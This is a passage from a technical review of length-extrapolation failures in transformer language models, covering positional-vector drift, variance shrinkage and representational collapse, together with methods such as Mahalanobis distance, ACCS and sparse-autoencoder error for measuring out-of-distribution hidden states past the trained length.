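The first four tokens kept their own vectors, and $\alpha$ adjusts the strength of the replacement. With a ratio of 2 and $\alpha = 1.1$ at layer 4, perplexity on books at 4,096 tokens fell from over 1,000 to 15.58, but within the trained length it rose from 11.92 to 13.54. In the NoPE model trained from scratch, a similar replacement lowered perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 110.7 to 29.5.

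This intervention changed only the hidden states. The weights, the attention formula and the number of tokens stayed the same, so the drifted vectors at layer 4 must cause much of the collapse in these models. Attention in the first four layers produced those vectors. Attention to more tokens in the early layers thus seems to cause the drift and, through it, to disrupt attention in the later layers.

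The evidence has limits. Dong and colleagues chose the layer, the ratio and $\alpha$ partly by looking at perplexity, and the best $\alpha$ was above 1 for one model and below 1 for the other. At 8,192 tokens, the first model's perplexity was still 73.79, which they attribute to the interpolation weakening from layer to layer.

*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* attributes the NoPE failure to dispersed attention instead. In its model, attention entropy and perplexity began to rise at the same length, and multiplying every attention score by 1.2 lowered perplexity on books at 4,096 tokens from 326.9 to 16.0. But when Dong and colleagues applied the same factor to their NoPE model, its positional vectors also stretched by a ratio of 2.56, so the improvement is consistent with both explanations.

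To see why sharper attention stretches positional vectors, suppose a head gives the first token a score of $s$ and all other tokens a score of 0. The first token's weight at position $t$ is then

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + t - 1}.$$

Adding $\ln 2$ to $s$ has the same effect as halving the number of other tokens. The token at position 4,095 then receives the signal that position 2,048 received in training.

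Dong and colleagues came closer to separating the two explanations by scaling only the attention scores between the first tokens and the rest. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens was 9.82, compared with 8.95 when they scaled every score and about 7.5 within the trained length. More attention to the first tokens leaves less for the rest of the text, so the improvement can't come from concentrating attention on relevant content. This counts against simple dilution but doesn't rule out the sink account, because the change also restores some of the sink's weight.

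### Positional vectors in rotary models

In the rotary model, the drift appears to result from the rotary angles. When Dong and colleagues doubled the text length and applied Dynamic NTK, which changes only the rotary frequencies, the positional vectors stretched by a ratio of 2.05. The stretched vectors had an average similarity of 0.99 to their closest originals, and perplexity did not rise. At four times the trained length, the ratio was 3.75, the similarity was 0.96, and perplexity rose by 0.76.

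*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* reports that multiplying all attention scores by a constant, which helped the NoPE model, did not extend a rotary model's context at any tested factor from 0.8 to 1.4. Dong and colleagues did not try replacing positional vectors in a rotary model, so unseen rotation angles may cause the failure directly, and the drift may be mostly a by-product.

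Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) show in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* that at least some rotary models use the positional part of their hidden states, even though RoPE already supplies distances. They averaged hidden states over 2,000 random strings and found individual coordinates that rise or fall steadily with token position in most layers of several models, some with explicit position encodings and some without.

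They then gave Mistral 7B, an open rotary model, a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for one of the values. In layers 2 to 8, they changed the causal mask so that the tokens of the correct pair could not attend to anything before the pair. Attention to that pair increased in layers 15 to 20, where they had changed neither the mask nor the position indices, and retrieval improved. Only the hidden states could have carried the effect to those layers. Subtracting a constant from one coordinate of a pair's hidden states also greatly increased attention to that pair. These inputs were within the trained length, so the results show that positional information in hidden states can influence attention, but not that its drift causes the collapse on longer texts.

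Absolute position may have little influence at most positions. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much absolute position helps predict attention scores once distance is known. In Llama 3.2 3B, absolute position explained 30 percent of the variance for the first five query positions, but 0.3 percent for positions 200 to 255. The main experiments used texts of 256 tokens, so they can't show whether the influence returns past the trained length.

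In Llama 3.2 1B, Ruscio and colleagues also removed the hidden-state direction that best predicts position. This reduced the effect of absolute position on the scores by just 3 percent. Position seems to be spread over many directions, which fits Song and Zhong's estimate that Llama 2's positional vectors occupy about nine dimensions. Subtracting a single direction would therefore probably not be enough to correct drift.

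### Norms, spread and other changes the average can miss

The size, or norm, of hidden states also changes, and its growth with depth is easy to confuse with growth along the text. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) notes that the norm grows from layer to layer because the model keeps adding to the residual stream without normalising it. Song and Zhong found that the average norm in GPT-2 increases more than a hundredfold with depth. This happens on short texts too, so only comparisons within one layer can show an effect of token position.

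Within a layer, the first token's hidden state has the largest norm, consistent with its massive activations. Ruscio and colleagues measured a norm of about 594 for the first token in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, around 14 times the typical norm of later tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a factor of 11 at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B.

The first token's unusually large norm can distort comparisons between short and long texts. If the first token has a norm of 14 and every other token has a norm of 1, the average norm is 2.3 in a ten-token text and 1.01 in a thousand-token text. The average falls by more than half even though every token after the first has the same norm.

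For later tokens, theory predicts a slight decline in norm rather than growth. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, analysed an untrained NoPE model with random inputs. Its attention weights are almost equal, so attention at position $m$ averages $m$ independent vectors, and the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. After the first attention block adds this output to the embedding, the variance of each coordinate is

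$$\sigma^2 + \frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m},$$

where $d$ is the size of the hidden state and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the initial weights and embeddings. With their values of 768 and 0.02, the typical norm falls by less than 3 percent between positions 2,048 and 4,096.

The average output in this untrained model is zero at every position, so a positional vector would contain no information about position, although the variance of the hidden states does. Chi and colleagues found the same shrinking variance in the lowest layer of a trained NoPE model on 512-token texts, but the higher layers deviated from this pattern. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points to another signal of position, the similarity of nearby embeddings.

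Measurements past the trained length are scarcer. *Mesa-Extrapolation* (2024) reports that the range of hidden-state values shifts markedly there. But hidden states change with position even on ordinary inputs. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary between texts, rises steadily with token position. A difference between hidden states at token 50 and token 5,000 is therefore not by itself a sign of failure. States past the trained length have to be compared with those at late positions that training covered.

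The decomposition also assumes that position and content add. Song and Zhong's version includes a separate leftover term for interactions between the two, whereas Dong and colleagues count these as part of the semantic vector. In the earlier example, suppose that the hidden states at position 20 were (6, 0) and (2, 4) instead of (5, 1) and (3, 3). The positional vector would still be (4, 2), but the remainders would be twice as long as at position 10. Replacing the positional vector would not correct this, because the doubling does not affect the average.

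## Whether hidden states blow up or become alike, and how generated text degrades

Positional vectors drift past the trained length, but because they are averages, they can't show whether individual values become extreme or whether different texts end up with similar hidden states. Published findings seem to conflict. *Mesa-Extrapolation* describes hidden-state values that "explode" as position increases, while *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) reports that attention outputs vary less from text to text as inputs get longer.

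### Coordinates that leave their usual range

The word "explode" comes from *Mesa-Extrapolation*'s summary of earlier work. In the paper's own experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat, which has a trained length of 4,096 tokens, was given a start token followed by the word "hello" 8,000 times. The researchers plotted 640 of the model's 4,096 hidden-state coordinates in the first 11 layers, for positions 4,000 to 5,000 and 7,001 to 8,001. Most of these coordinates changed abruptly somewhere along the plot. With ReRoPE, which treats every distance above a fixed limit as equal to that limit, each coordinate kept nearly the same value throughout.

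The plot probably exaggerates how abrupt the change is. It places position 7,001 directly after position 5,000, and the clearest jump is at that join. A gradual change over the 2,000 missing positions would also look like a jump there.

In a second test, with up to 16,000 tokens, the researchers searched the first 20 coordinates for a threshold that would predict failure. They set each threshold at the coordinate's value at position 4,096, and the unmodified model crossed it just after that position. This is weak evidence, because any coordinate that moves steadily in one direction would cross a threshold set this way.

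The results for the extrapolation methods are more informative. With dynamic NTK, the four coordinates shown crossed their thresholds at around 12,000 tokens, and the model's predictions began to worsen after about 11,000. With ReRoPE, the coordinates stayed within their thresholds and the model kept working. But "explode" seems too strong, because other coordinates had no clear threshold and neither test measured the norm of the hidden states.

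In the paper's theoretical model, the coordinate that signals failure actually falls. For a NoPE transformer with hand-picked weights and a trained length of $M$, its value at position $t$ is

$$\mathcal{H} + \frac{M}{t} - 1.$$

This equals $\mathcal{H}$ at the trained length and $\mathcal{H} - 0.5$ at twice that length, and it never drops below $\mathcal{H} - 1$. The theorem shows that a coordinate can cross a threshold at the trained length, but the claim that the model then fails is an assumption.

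Repeating one word helps locate the source of the change. If all 8,001 tokens were identical, their value vectors would be too, and any weighted average of them would be that same vector. Every position would have the same hidden state in every layer, whatever the rotary angles. Only the start token is different, so every difference between positions must come from the attention weight on that token. The start token is also the likely attention sink. The result therefore fits the accounts based on failing sinks and drifting positional vectors, but it does not show what happens to content.

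### Why averaging over more tokens reduces variance

The opposite effect follows from how averages behave. Suppose a head gives equal weight to $n$ tokens, and one coordinate of their value vectors varies independently from token to token with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the head's output in that coordinate is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\Big) = \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

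Going from 16 tokens to 16,384 therefore reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 32. If the weights are unequal but don't depend on the values, the variance is $\sigma^2\sum_i a_i^2$. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token keeps nearly all its variance at any length, so the effect depends on attention entropy rising with length.

Real attention weights do depend on the tokens. Li and colleagues argue that the variance still falls to zero if the query is fixed, the tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary, and their values average zero. One step of the proof is invalid. It discards the negative products of pairs of values and then treats the remaining products as if they averaged zero. The conclusion survives, however, and doesn't need the assumption about the average. With $s_i$ as the score of token $i$, the output is

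$$o = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

The numerator and denominator are both averages of $n$ independent terms, so as $n$ grows, each approaches a fixed value, with random deviations of order $1/\sqrt n$. The output therefore approaches a vector $\mu$ that is the same for every text, and its variance around $\mu$ falls as $1/n$.

Words in real text are not independent, so Li and colleagues also measured the effect. They took one coordinate of the attention output in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B and computed its standard deviation over 100 sequences of each length. For random tokens without position encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, as predicted. It also fell clearly with position encoding, for both random tokens and real sentences.

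These sentences were ordinary inputs for the model, so the effect does not depend on passing the trained length. The paper presents it as a finding about "today's frontier models", which is a broad claim to base on one coordinate in the first layer of a model with a billion parameters. Shrinking variance is also not necessarily harmful, since Chi and colleagues treat the same shrinkage as a source of positional information for NoPE models.

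### What normalisation can restore

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then usually applies a learned scale and shift. Whether this undoes the shrinkage depends on $\mu$.

- Suppose $\mu$ is zero. A text produces the output (1, −2, 1), and a text 100 times longer produces (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). Before the learned scale and shift, normalisation turns both into (0.71, −1.41, 0.71), so the next layer gets the same input.
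- Suppose instead that $\mu$ is (2, 0, −2). The outputs are then (3, −2, −1) and (2.1, −0.2, −1.9), and normalisation gives (1.39, −0.93, −0.46) and (1.28, −0.12, −1.16). The longer text's vector is now close to (1.22, 0, −1.22), the result of normalising $\mu$ alone.

In the second case, normalisation restores the overall size of the output, but the part specific to the text stays small. Li and colleagues similarly found that normalising after attention kept the spread of coordinates within each output vector steadier, but the variance of each coordinate across texts still fell.

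They tested the effect on accuracy with a one-layer model that had a single attention head, no residual connection and no other normalisation. They trained it on lists of up to 16 items whose order didn't matter, and tested it on much longer lists. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 100 training runs.

| Number of items | 16 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest item | 99.6 | 78.0 | 44.2 | 20.8 |
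| The same, with normalisation | 99.6 | 81.0 | 49.2 | 22.6 |
| Looking up a key | 99.3 | 67.6 | 38.7 | 17.8 |
| The same, with normalisation | 99.4 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 22.4 |

Normalisation always improved accuracy on longer lists, but by less than six percentage points. Training on longer lists helped far more. When trained on lists of up to 256 items, the model looked up keys among 16,384 items with 77.8 percent accuracy without normalisation and 82.6 percent with it. The change in scale therefore seems to cause only a small part of the failure. Much of the rest probably comes from dilution of the relevant item's weight.

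Language models may behave differently from the toy model because they add the attention output to the residual stream and normalise the sum. The token's own embedding doesn't shrink as the text grows, so if the attention output shrank, it would make up a smaller share of the hidden state, and normalising the sum wouldn't restore that share. The toy model has no residual stream, so it can't show how much this matters.

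### When two inputs produce almost the same hidden state

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that when two sequences differ only in that one repeats the last token once more, the final hidden states of their last tokens become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. They call this representational collapse. Once the difference is too small for the computer's number format to represent, the model must make the same prediction for both sequences.

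The proof goes layer by layer. The last tokens of the two inputs have the same embedding, so only attention can make their hidden states differ. As the text grows, the attention weight on the extra token shrinks towards zero, and the weights on earlier tokens become nearly equal in the two inputs. The first layer's outputs therefore converge, which makes the next layer's outputs converge too.

For example, suppose a head averages equally over $n$ ones followed by a zero, or over $n$ ones followed by two zeros. With 100 ones, the averages are 0.990 and 0.980. With 2,000 ones, they are 0.9995 and 0.9990. In bfloat16, a common low-precision format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so 0.9995 and 0.9990 are both stored as 1.

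The theorem requires the inputs to end in the same token, because otherwise the residual connection could keep the two states apart. It also requires that token representations stay bounded and that the position encoding matter less and less with distance, because an extra token puts all earlier tokens one step further away. Barbero and colleagues give an example without this fading, in which the scores alternate between 1 and 0 and the two inputs have opposite patterns. The total difference between the attention weights stays at about 0.92 (out of a possible 2) at any length. RoPE doesn't strictly meet the fading condition either, since its rotations never fade, so measurements matter more than the theorem for most current models.

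Barbero and colleagues measured how hidden states become alike in Gemma 7B. When they asked the model to count a row of ones, adding another one to a row of about 50 changed the last layer's state by an amount near the limit of numerical precision. Gemma's trained length is about 8,000 tokens, so exceeding it did not cause this collapse. The states with and without the added digit converged more slowly when the digits were random, and in a copying task, commas after every third digit kept them well apart.

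They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, and at around 300 digits it began to answer "one" instead of "zero". Representational collapse is a plausible explanation, but they didn't test the link within one model, because they examined hidden states in Gemma and answers from Gemini.

A related effect makes tokens within the same text alike. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* distinguishes representational collapse, which depends on context length, from rank collapse, in which all the hidden states in a text approach their average as the model gets deeper. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified model that longer texts can also cause rank collapse. All tokens collapse towards one direction if the attention scores grow too slowly with the text length $n$, and tokens stop mixing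 if the scores grow too fast. The boundary is at growth proportional to $\log n$. Trained models also have attention sinks, which protect against over-mixing, so they may not behave like the simplified model.

### Why the findings are compatible

| | What changes | What is compared | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mesa-Extrapolation* | Single coordinates of the hidden state | Positions within one text | Past the trained length |
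| Li and colleagues | Variance of the attention output | Different texts of the same length | At any length |
| Barbero and colleagues | Final hidden state of the last token | Two texts that differ by a repeated token | At any length |

A hidden-state coordinate can leave its usual range while varying less between texts. For example, its mean across texts might rise from 1 at position 4,000 to 6 at position 8,000, while its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.7. Its positional part would then be far from its earlier values, but the texts' values would be more alike.

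The "hello" experiment shows the two effects on the same text. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state at position 7,500 is the last-token state of a 7,500-token input, and the next position gives the state for the same input with its last token repeated. Barbero and colleagues study these same pairs. With ReRoPE, the coordinates hardly differed between positions, which *Mesa-Extrapolation* takes as a sign of successful extrapolation. Representational collapse would look the same, and a model in that state might be unable to count the words. Similar hidden states are harmless when the inputs should lead to the same prediction, but hidden states can stay in their usual range and still carry too little information.

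Vanishing variance is also too gradual to explain a sudden collapse. Under the $1/n$ law, doubling the text length reduces the standard deviation by only 29 percent. The drift in positional values is a better candidate explanation for an abrupt failure, though nobody has shown that the coordinates in these plots cause it.

### What the generated text looks like

Perplexity tests use text the model didn't write. When the model generates text, its own output becomes part of the input, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

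*Mesa-Extrapolation* measured this degradation by asking Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise government reports. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, fell from 36.6 for reports of about 4,000 tokens to 9.4 at 5,000, 1.6 at 6,000 and zero from 7,000 on. With dynamic NTK, the score was still 35.4 at 11,000 tokens. Each figure averages only eight reports, but the drop is too large for the small sample to matter. A score of zero can mean either that the model produced nonsense or that it stopped immediately.

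Generated text can have low perplexity even when it repeats itself. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) found low perplexity in text that had degenerated into loops. If a model gives each token of a loop a probability of 0.95, the loop's perplexity is about 1.05.

A repetition loop doesn't show that a model has gone past its trained length. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) classifies runaway generation in several recent models without relating it to context length. In some cases the model wrote a reason to stop, such as that it was repeating itself, and then continued. Extremely long answers could fall just below the threshold for repetition, and a short answer could be extremely repetitive and still end appropriately. A study of long inputs would therefore have to measure length, repetition and quality separately.

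The most detailed count of failures is in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026), which tested five speech models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers replayed 40 recorded conversations for up to an hour and noted when repetition, prolonged silence and gibberish first appeared. All five models either broke down or ran out of context. Two of them, Moshi and PersonaPlex, store the keys and values of only the most recent 3,000 frames, about four minutes of conversation. The table gives the percentage of replays with each failure, before and after the researchers applied two fixes without retraining.

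| | Moshi, before | Moshi, after | PersonaPlex, before | PersonaPlex, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 65 | 0 | 90 | 2.5 |
| Prolonged silence | 100 | 7.5 | 85 | 47.5 |
| Gibberish | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

One fix keeps the first frame's keys and values in memory when the window moves on. Kim and colleagues tested whether dropping them caused the gibberish. Every run ended in gibberish when they kept no early frames, but none did when they kept the first frame. When they kept a single later frame instead, at least one run failed for each frame they tried. They suspect that the models depend on the first frame because every training segment began with one, although they could confirm this only in Moshi's fine-tuning code.

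Gibberish began after about 2.7 windows, rather than as soon as the first frame left the window, and this delay grew in proportion to the window's size. The delay may arise because frames that the model processed while the first one was still available remain in memory for another window and pass on some of its influence.

Repetition had a different cause. Its onset didn't depend on the size of the window, and a word became more likely to recur after the model had recently produced it. The more times the researchers inserted the word "purple" into a model's recent output, the more often the model repeated it. The second fix lowers the probability of recently used words and counteracts long silences.

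These experiments link gibberish to the loss of the first frame. Llama 2 similarly collapsed when Xiao and colleagues removed its first tokens. The experiments don't show what happens under direct extrapolation, because the moving window limits both the distances and the number of frames. Kim and colleagues also changed what the models could attend to but didn't measure the hidden states. BayLing-Duplex, which keeps the whole conversation, also fell into silence and gibberish before it reached its context limit, but they didn't test why.

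*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) studied copying errors by observing attention patterns in a rotary model that had learned to locate the next token to copy partly by its position. Past the trained length, the attention pattern that marked this position became discontinuous and then broke down. The model also matched tokens by the surrounding text, which caused errors on repeated passages even within the trained length, so not every copying error comes from a failure of position.

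A model can also write fluent text while failing to use distant parts of its input. In *Mesa-Extrapolation*, LM-Infinite kept perplexity low and still produced usable summaries of 11,000-token reports, with a ROUGE-1 score of 29.4, but it did poorly at retrieving a password hidden in a long text because it discards part of the input. Models with rescaled rotary angles can attend to the whole input and still neglect distant text, which Gelberg and colleagues attribute to how rescaling shifts attention at long distances.

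## Measuring how far long-input activations lie from the training distribution

Hidden states change with position even on ordinary texts. To show that a state at a late position is out of distribution, researchers therefore need a set of normal states, a measure of distance from them, and a way to rule out other causes of the difference.

### What changes when the input gets longer

A hidden state at token 8,000 of a novel differs from one at token 500 of a web page in three ways. Its position index is higher, so attention spans greater distances. It draws on 8,000 tokens instead of 500. It also comes from a different kind of text, because documents that reach token 8,000 are mostly books, contracts, transcripts and the like. The greater distance corresponds to the unseen-angles account, and the higher token count to the competing dilution account. The kind of text would affect hidden states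 even in a model that handled long inputs well.

Some designs vary only one of these factors, or come close.

| Design | Distances between tokens | Tokens attended to | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every position index | Same | Same | Same |
| Skip indices in the middle of a short text | Longer | Same | Same |
| Cap the distances in a long text | Within the trained range | More | More text |
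| Put one passage after fillers of different length | Longer | More | Same passage, more filler |
| Shuffle the context | Same | Same | Same tokens in a new order |

In a rotary model, adding a constant such as 10,000 to every position index is a control, because it should leave every hidden state unchanged. Any difference that appears is rounding error. In a model that adds a position vector to each embedding, the same shift would test how position affects the hidden states.

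In a rotary model, the position indices of a short text need a gap to produce distances not seen in training. Suppose the trained length is 4,096 and the text has 1,000 tokens. If the first half is numbered 0 to 499 and the second half 7,500 to 7,999, the halves are at least 7,001 positions apart, but the text is the same and no token attends to more than 1,000 tokens. Because any gap is unusual, the comparison should be with a text whose gap stays within the trained range, for example with the second half starting at 3,000. A gap right after the first token would separately test the effect of that token, the likely attention sink, because only it would be at unseen distances from the others.

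How a model reacts to a gap also depends on its training. Golowich and colleagues trained a model on 64-token contexts with PoSE, a method that skips position indices during training. The model predicted better with 128 tokens of context than with 64, so it could use text beyond its training length.

The filler design is closer to how people use long inputs. Researchers can place the same 300-token passage after, for example, 1,000, 3,000 or 7,000 tokens of other text and compare its hidden states token by token. Extending the filler at the start helps by keeping the text just before the passage the same. Averaging over many unrelated fillers removes most of the effects specific to any one of them. Distance and token count still increase together, so researchers can detect a shift with this design but can't tell which of the two caused it.

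Shuffling the context keeps the distances, the token count and the word frequencies fixed. It measures how much a hidden state depends on the order of the earlier text, not how unusual the state is.

### Changes in mean and norm

The simplest measures compare averages. With $N$ hidden states from long inputs and $N$ from short ones, all from the same layer, the shift in the mean and the ratio of the norms are

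$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{\text{long}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{\text{short}}, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i^{\text{long}}\rVert}{\sum_i \lVert h_i^{\text{short}}\rVert}.$$

Dong and colleagues report the similarity of positional vectors, which is a version of the first measure computed at each position. Hidden states can spread out or draw together without changing their mean, or change direction completely without changing their norm. Both measures are sensitive to the few tokens and coordinates with massive activations, so it makes sense to leave out the first token and check whether one or two coordinates produce the whole effect.

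The length of $\delta$ is hard to interpret without knowing how much the states normally vary in that direction. A shift of 1 is small in a direction where the standard deviation is 2 but extreme in one where it is 0.1.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If normal states have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance of a state $h$ is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

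When the coordinates are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each coordinate's deviation by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

In a two-dimensional example, hidden states on short inputs have mean (10, 0). The coordinates are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

- A long input gives the state (10, 1). Its cosine similarity to the mean is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.995, so it seems almost unchanged. Its Mahalanobis distance is $1/0.1 = 10$, far outside anything in the short inputs.
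- A short input gives the state (14, 0). It lies four times as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 2.

Cosine similarity fails here because the states share a large component, the 10 in the first coordinate, which largely determines the angle between them. Real hidden states often share such a component.

Mahalanobis distance can also make hidden states seem more typical than usual when they become alike, as in representational collapse. If every long input produced exactly (10, 0), the distance would be zero, even though the states would no longer carry any information about the text. An average distance well below the normal one should therefore count as a warning too.

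The measure also becomes less sensitive in high dimensions. By construction, $D^2$ averages $d$ over the normal states, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a typical state has a distance of about 64. Moving one state by 10 standard deviations in a single direction adds about 100 to $D^2$, which raises $D$ from 64 to only 64.8. If the states are roughly normally distributed, $D^2$ already has a standard deviation of about 90, so the shift would be hard to see in a single state. The shift is much easier to detect by averaging many long-input states and measuring the distance between their mean and the mean of the normal states. Estimating $\Sigma$ takes many more than 4,096 states, preferably from many documents, because neighbouring tokens have similar states.

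A large distance doesn't show that the model is in trouble, either. Later layers may ignore the direction in which the states have moved.

### Classifiers that separate short from long inputs

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish long-input states from short-input ones and test it on documents it hasn't seen. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random long-input state above a random short-input one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

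If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best possible AUC follows from the Mahalanobis distance $D$ between their means:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\big(D/\sqrt{2}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 1 gives 0.76 and a distance of 3 gives 0.98.

Classifiers easily detect small shifts in high dimensions. Suppose each of 4,096 independent coordinates shifts by 0.05 standard deviations. The distance between the means is then $0.05 \times 64 = 3.2$ standard deviations, and the AUC is 0.99. Nearly perfect separation can therefore come from a change that is negligible in every coordinate. Hidden states also encode position, so a good classifier could probably separate token 500 from token 3,000 in a model trained at 4,096. The AUC past the trained length is therefore only informative when compared with the AUC for two lengths that training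 covered. If that baseline is already near 1, the AUC can't rise enough to reveal a further change.

A linear classifier misses changes that don't shift the means, such as a loss of variance. A nonlinear classifier can detect these changes, but it can also detect differences in genre more easily, so matching the documents matters even more.

### Cosine similarity with a baseline

Cosine similarity becomes more useful once it is corrected for the common component. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, split each input into a long prefix and a short suffix. They ran the model once with the original prefix and once with its tokens shuffled, and compared the hidden states $h_i$ and $h'_i$ of the same suffix token. From the average similarity they subtracted a baseline, the average similarity between the states of different suffix tokens:

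$$\text{ACCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(h_i, h'_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\big[\cos(h_i, h_j)\big].$$

ACCS stands for anisotropy-calibrated cosine similarity. Anisotropy is the tendency of all the states to point partly the same way, so the similarity between a token's original state and its state after the prefix is shuffled has to be compared with a baseline, the average similarity between different tokens' states. The baseline includes states from both the original and the shuffled runs. If the baseline is 0.3, a similarity of 0.95 means that shuffling changed the state little. If the baseline is 0.99, the same similarity means that the token's two states are less alike than the states of different tokens are on average. A high ACCS therefore means that the order of the prefix has little effect on the state.

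This is one of the few measurements of hidden states past a model's trained length. The table shows results for sequences of random tokens with a repeated pattern added. The small rotary model has about 500 million parameters.

| Model and trained length | Input length | Similarity after shuffling | Baseline | ACCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotary model, 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.931 | 0.624 | 0.307 |
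| | 2,048 | 0.666 | 0.707 | −0.040 |
| | 16,384 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3 8B, about 8,000 | 8,192 | 0.672 | 0.543 | 0.129 |
| | 20,480 | 0.643 | 0.666 | −0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 128,000 | 8,192 | 0.697 | 0.500 | 0.197 |
| | 20,480 | 0.477 | 0.380 | 0.096 |

At 16,384 tokens, shuffling hardly changes the small model's states, but any two of its states are almost equally similar. Without the baseline, the model would therefore seem more stable at this length than at its trained length. This fits the evidence that hidden states can become alike, and here the effect is large and occurs past the trained length.

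A low ACCS is harder to interpret. ACCS cannot exceed one minus the baseline, so it must be low when all the states are alike. For the small model at 16,384 tokens, this limit is 0.043. ACCS also falls in Llama 3.1, which is well within its trained length, because the repeated pattern becomes easier to recognise as the sequence grows, and shuffling destroys that pattern. The baseline distinguishes the two Llama models better because it rises with length in Llama 3 and falls in Llama 3.1.

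But a rising baseline doesn't reliably indicate failure. Sun and Hsieh also trained an ALiBi model and a hybrid that combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory through the text. In both models, the baseline rose from about 0.6 at 1,024 tokens to about 0.8 at 16,384. At 16,384 tokens, the ALiBi model had a perplexity of 541 on books, while the hybrid had a perplexity of 78.

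Sun and Hsieh's results on books are easier to interpret because they varied how much of the prefix they shuffled, starting from the beginning. In Llama 3 8B, past its trained length, shuffling the first 40 percent lowered the similarity to 0.65, and shuffling the whole prefix lowered it only to 0.63. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was still 0.97 after shuffling the first 90 percent and fell to 0.85 only when the shuffling included the text next to the suffix. The baselines hardly changed in either model. Llama 3's states thus depended heavily on the order of very distant text, a dependence they describe as absorbing noise. The two models were trained differently, so length may not explain the whole difference.

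One of their experiments comes close to isolating the rotary angles. They ran the small model on books at 4,096 tokens with more than 40 different RoPE bases, without retraining it. Raising the base from 50,000 to 100,000 lowered the baseline in the last layer from 0.70 to 0.50 and perplexity on the suffix from 801 to 39. The weights, texts and number of tokens were the same, so the angles must have caused much of the similarity between states. But the geometry didn't track the model's performance very closely. Bases of 85,000 and 180,000 gave similar perplexities (49 and 46), but average retrieval accuracy was 43 percent with the first and 24 percent with the second, which had the higher ACCS.

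Since cosine similarity doesn't depend on norms, Sun and Hsieh also computed dot products and a measure of how unevenly the states spread over directions. Both rose along with the baseline.

### Sparse autoencoders as a distance measure

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden state from a few learned features. In its basic form, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz.$$

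Here $D$ is a matrix of learned directions, not the distance above, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. There are far more features than coordinates in $h$, but training pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Researchers mainly use the features to interpret a model. The autoencoder can also measure how far a state is from its training data, because it learns to rebuild the kinds of state it saw in training and should do worse on others. A higher reconstruction error, $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$, or more active features suggests that a state is unlike those seen in training.

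*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 autoencoders across every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using documents cut to 1,024 tokens, and then tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens of each document, the reconstruction error was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The deterioration had levelled off by the end of the documents.

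The test inputs were longer than the autoencoders' training length, but their 8,192 tokens were only about 6 percent of the 128,000 that Llama 3.1 can handle. The result therefore shows how well an interpretability tool fitted on short texts carries over to later positions in a model that is working normally. It is not direct evidence about extrapolation. The source of the text also changed, from a general training corpus to a benchmark of long documents. Comparing the last 1,024 tokens with the first 1,024 of the same documents would remove most of that difference, and the effect of length alone could be larger or smaller than 12 percent.

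Some increase is normal even without a change of source. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, measured reconstruction error by position in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, on text like that used to train the autoencoders. Their standard evaluation used sequences of 1,024 tokens. The error started near zero and rose steeply over the first few tokens, but the later pattern depended on where in the layer they measured it:

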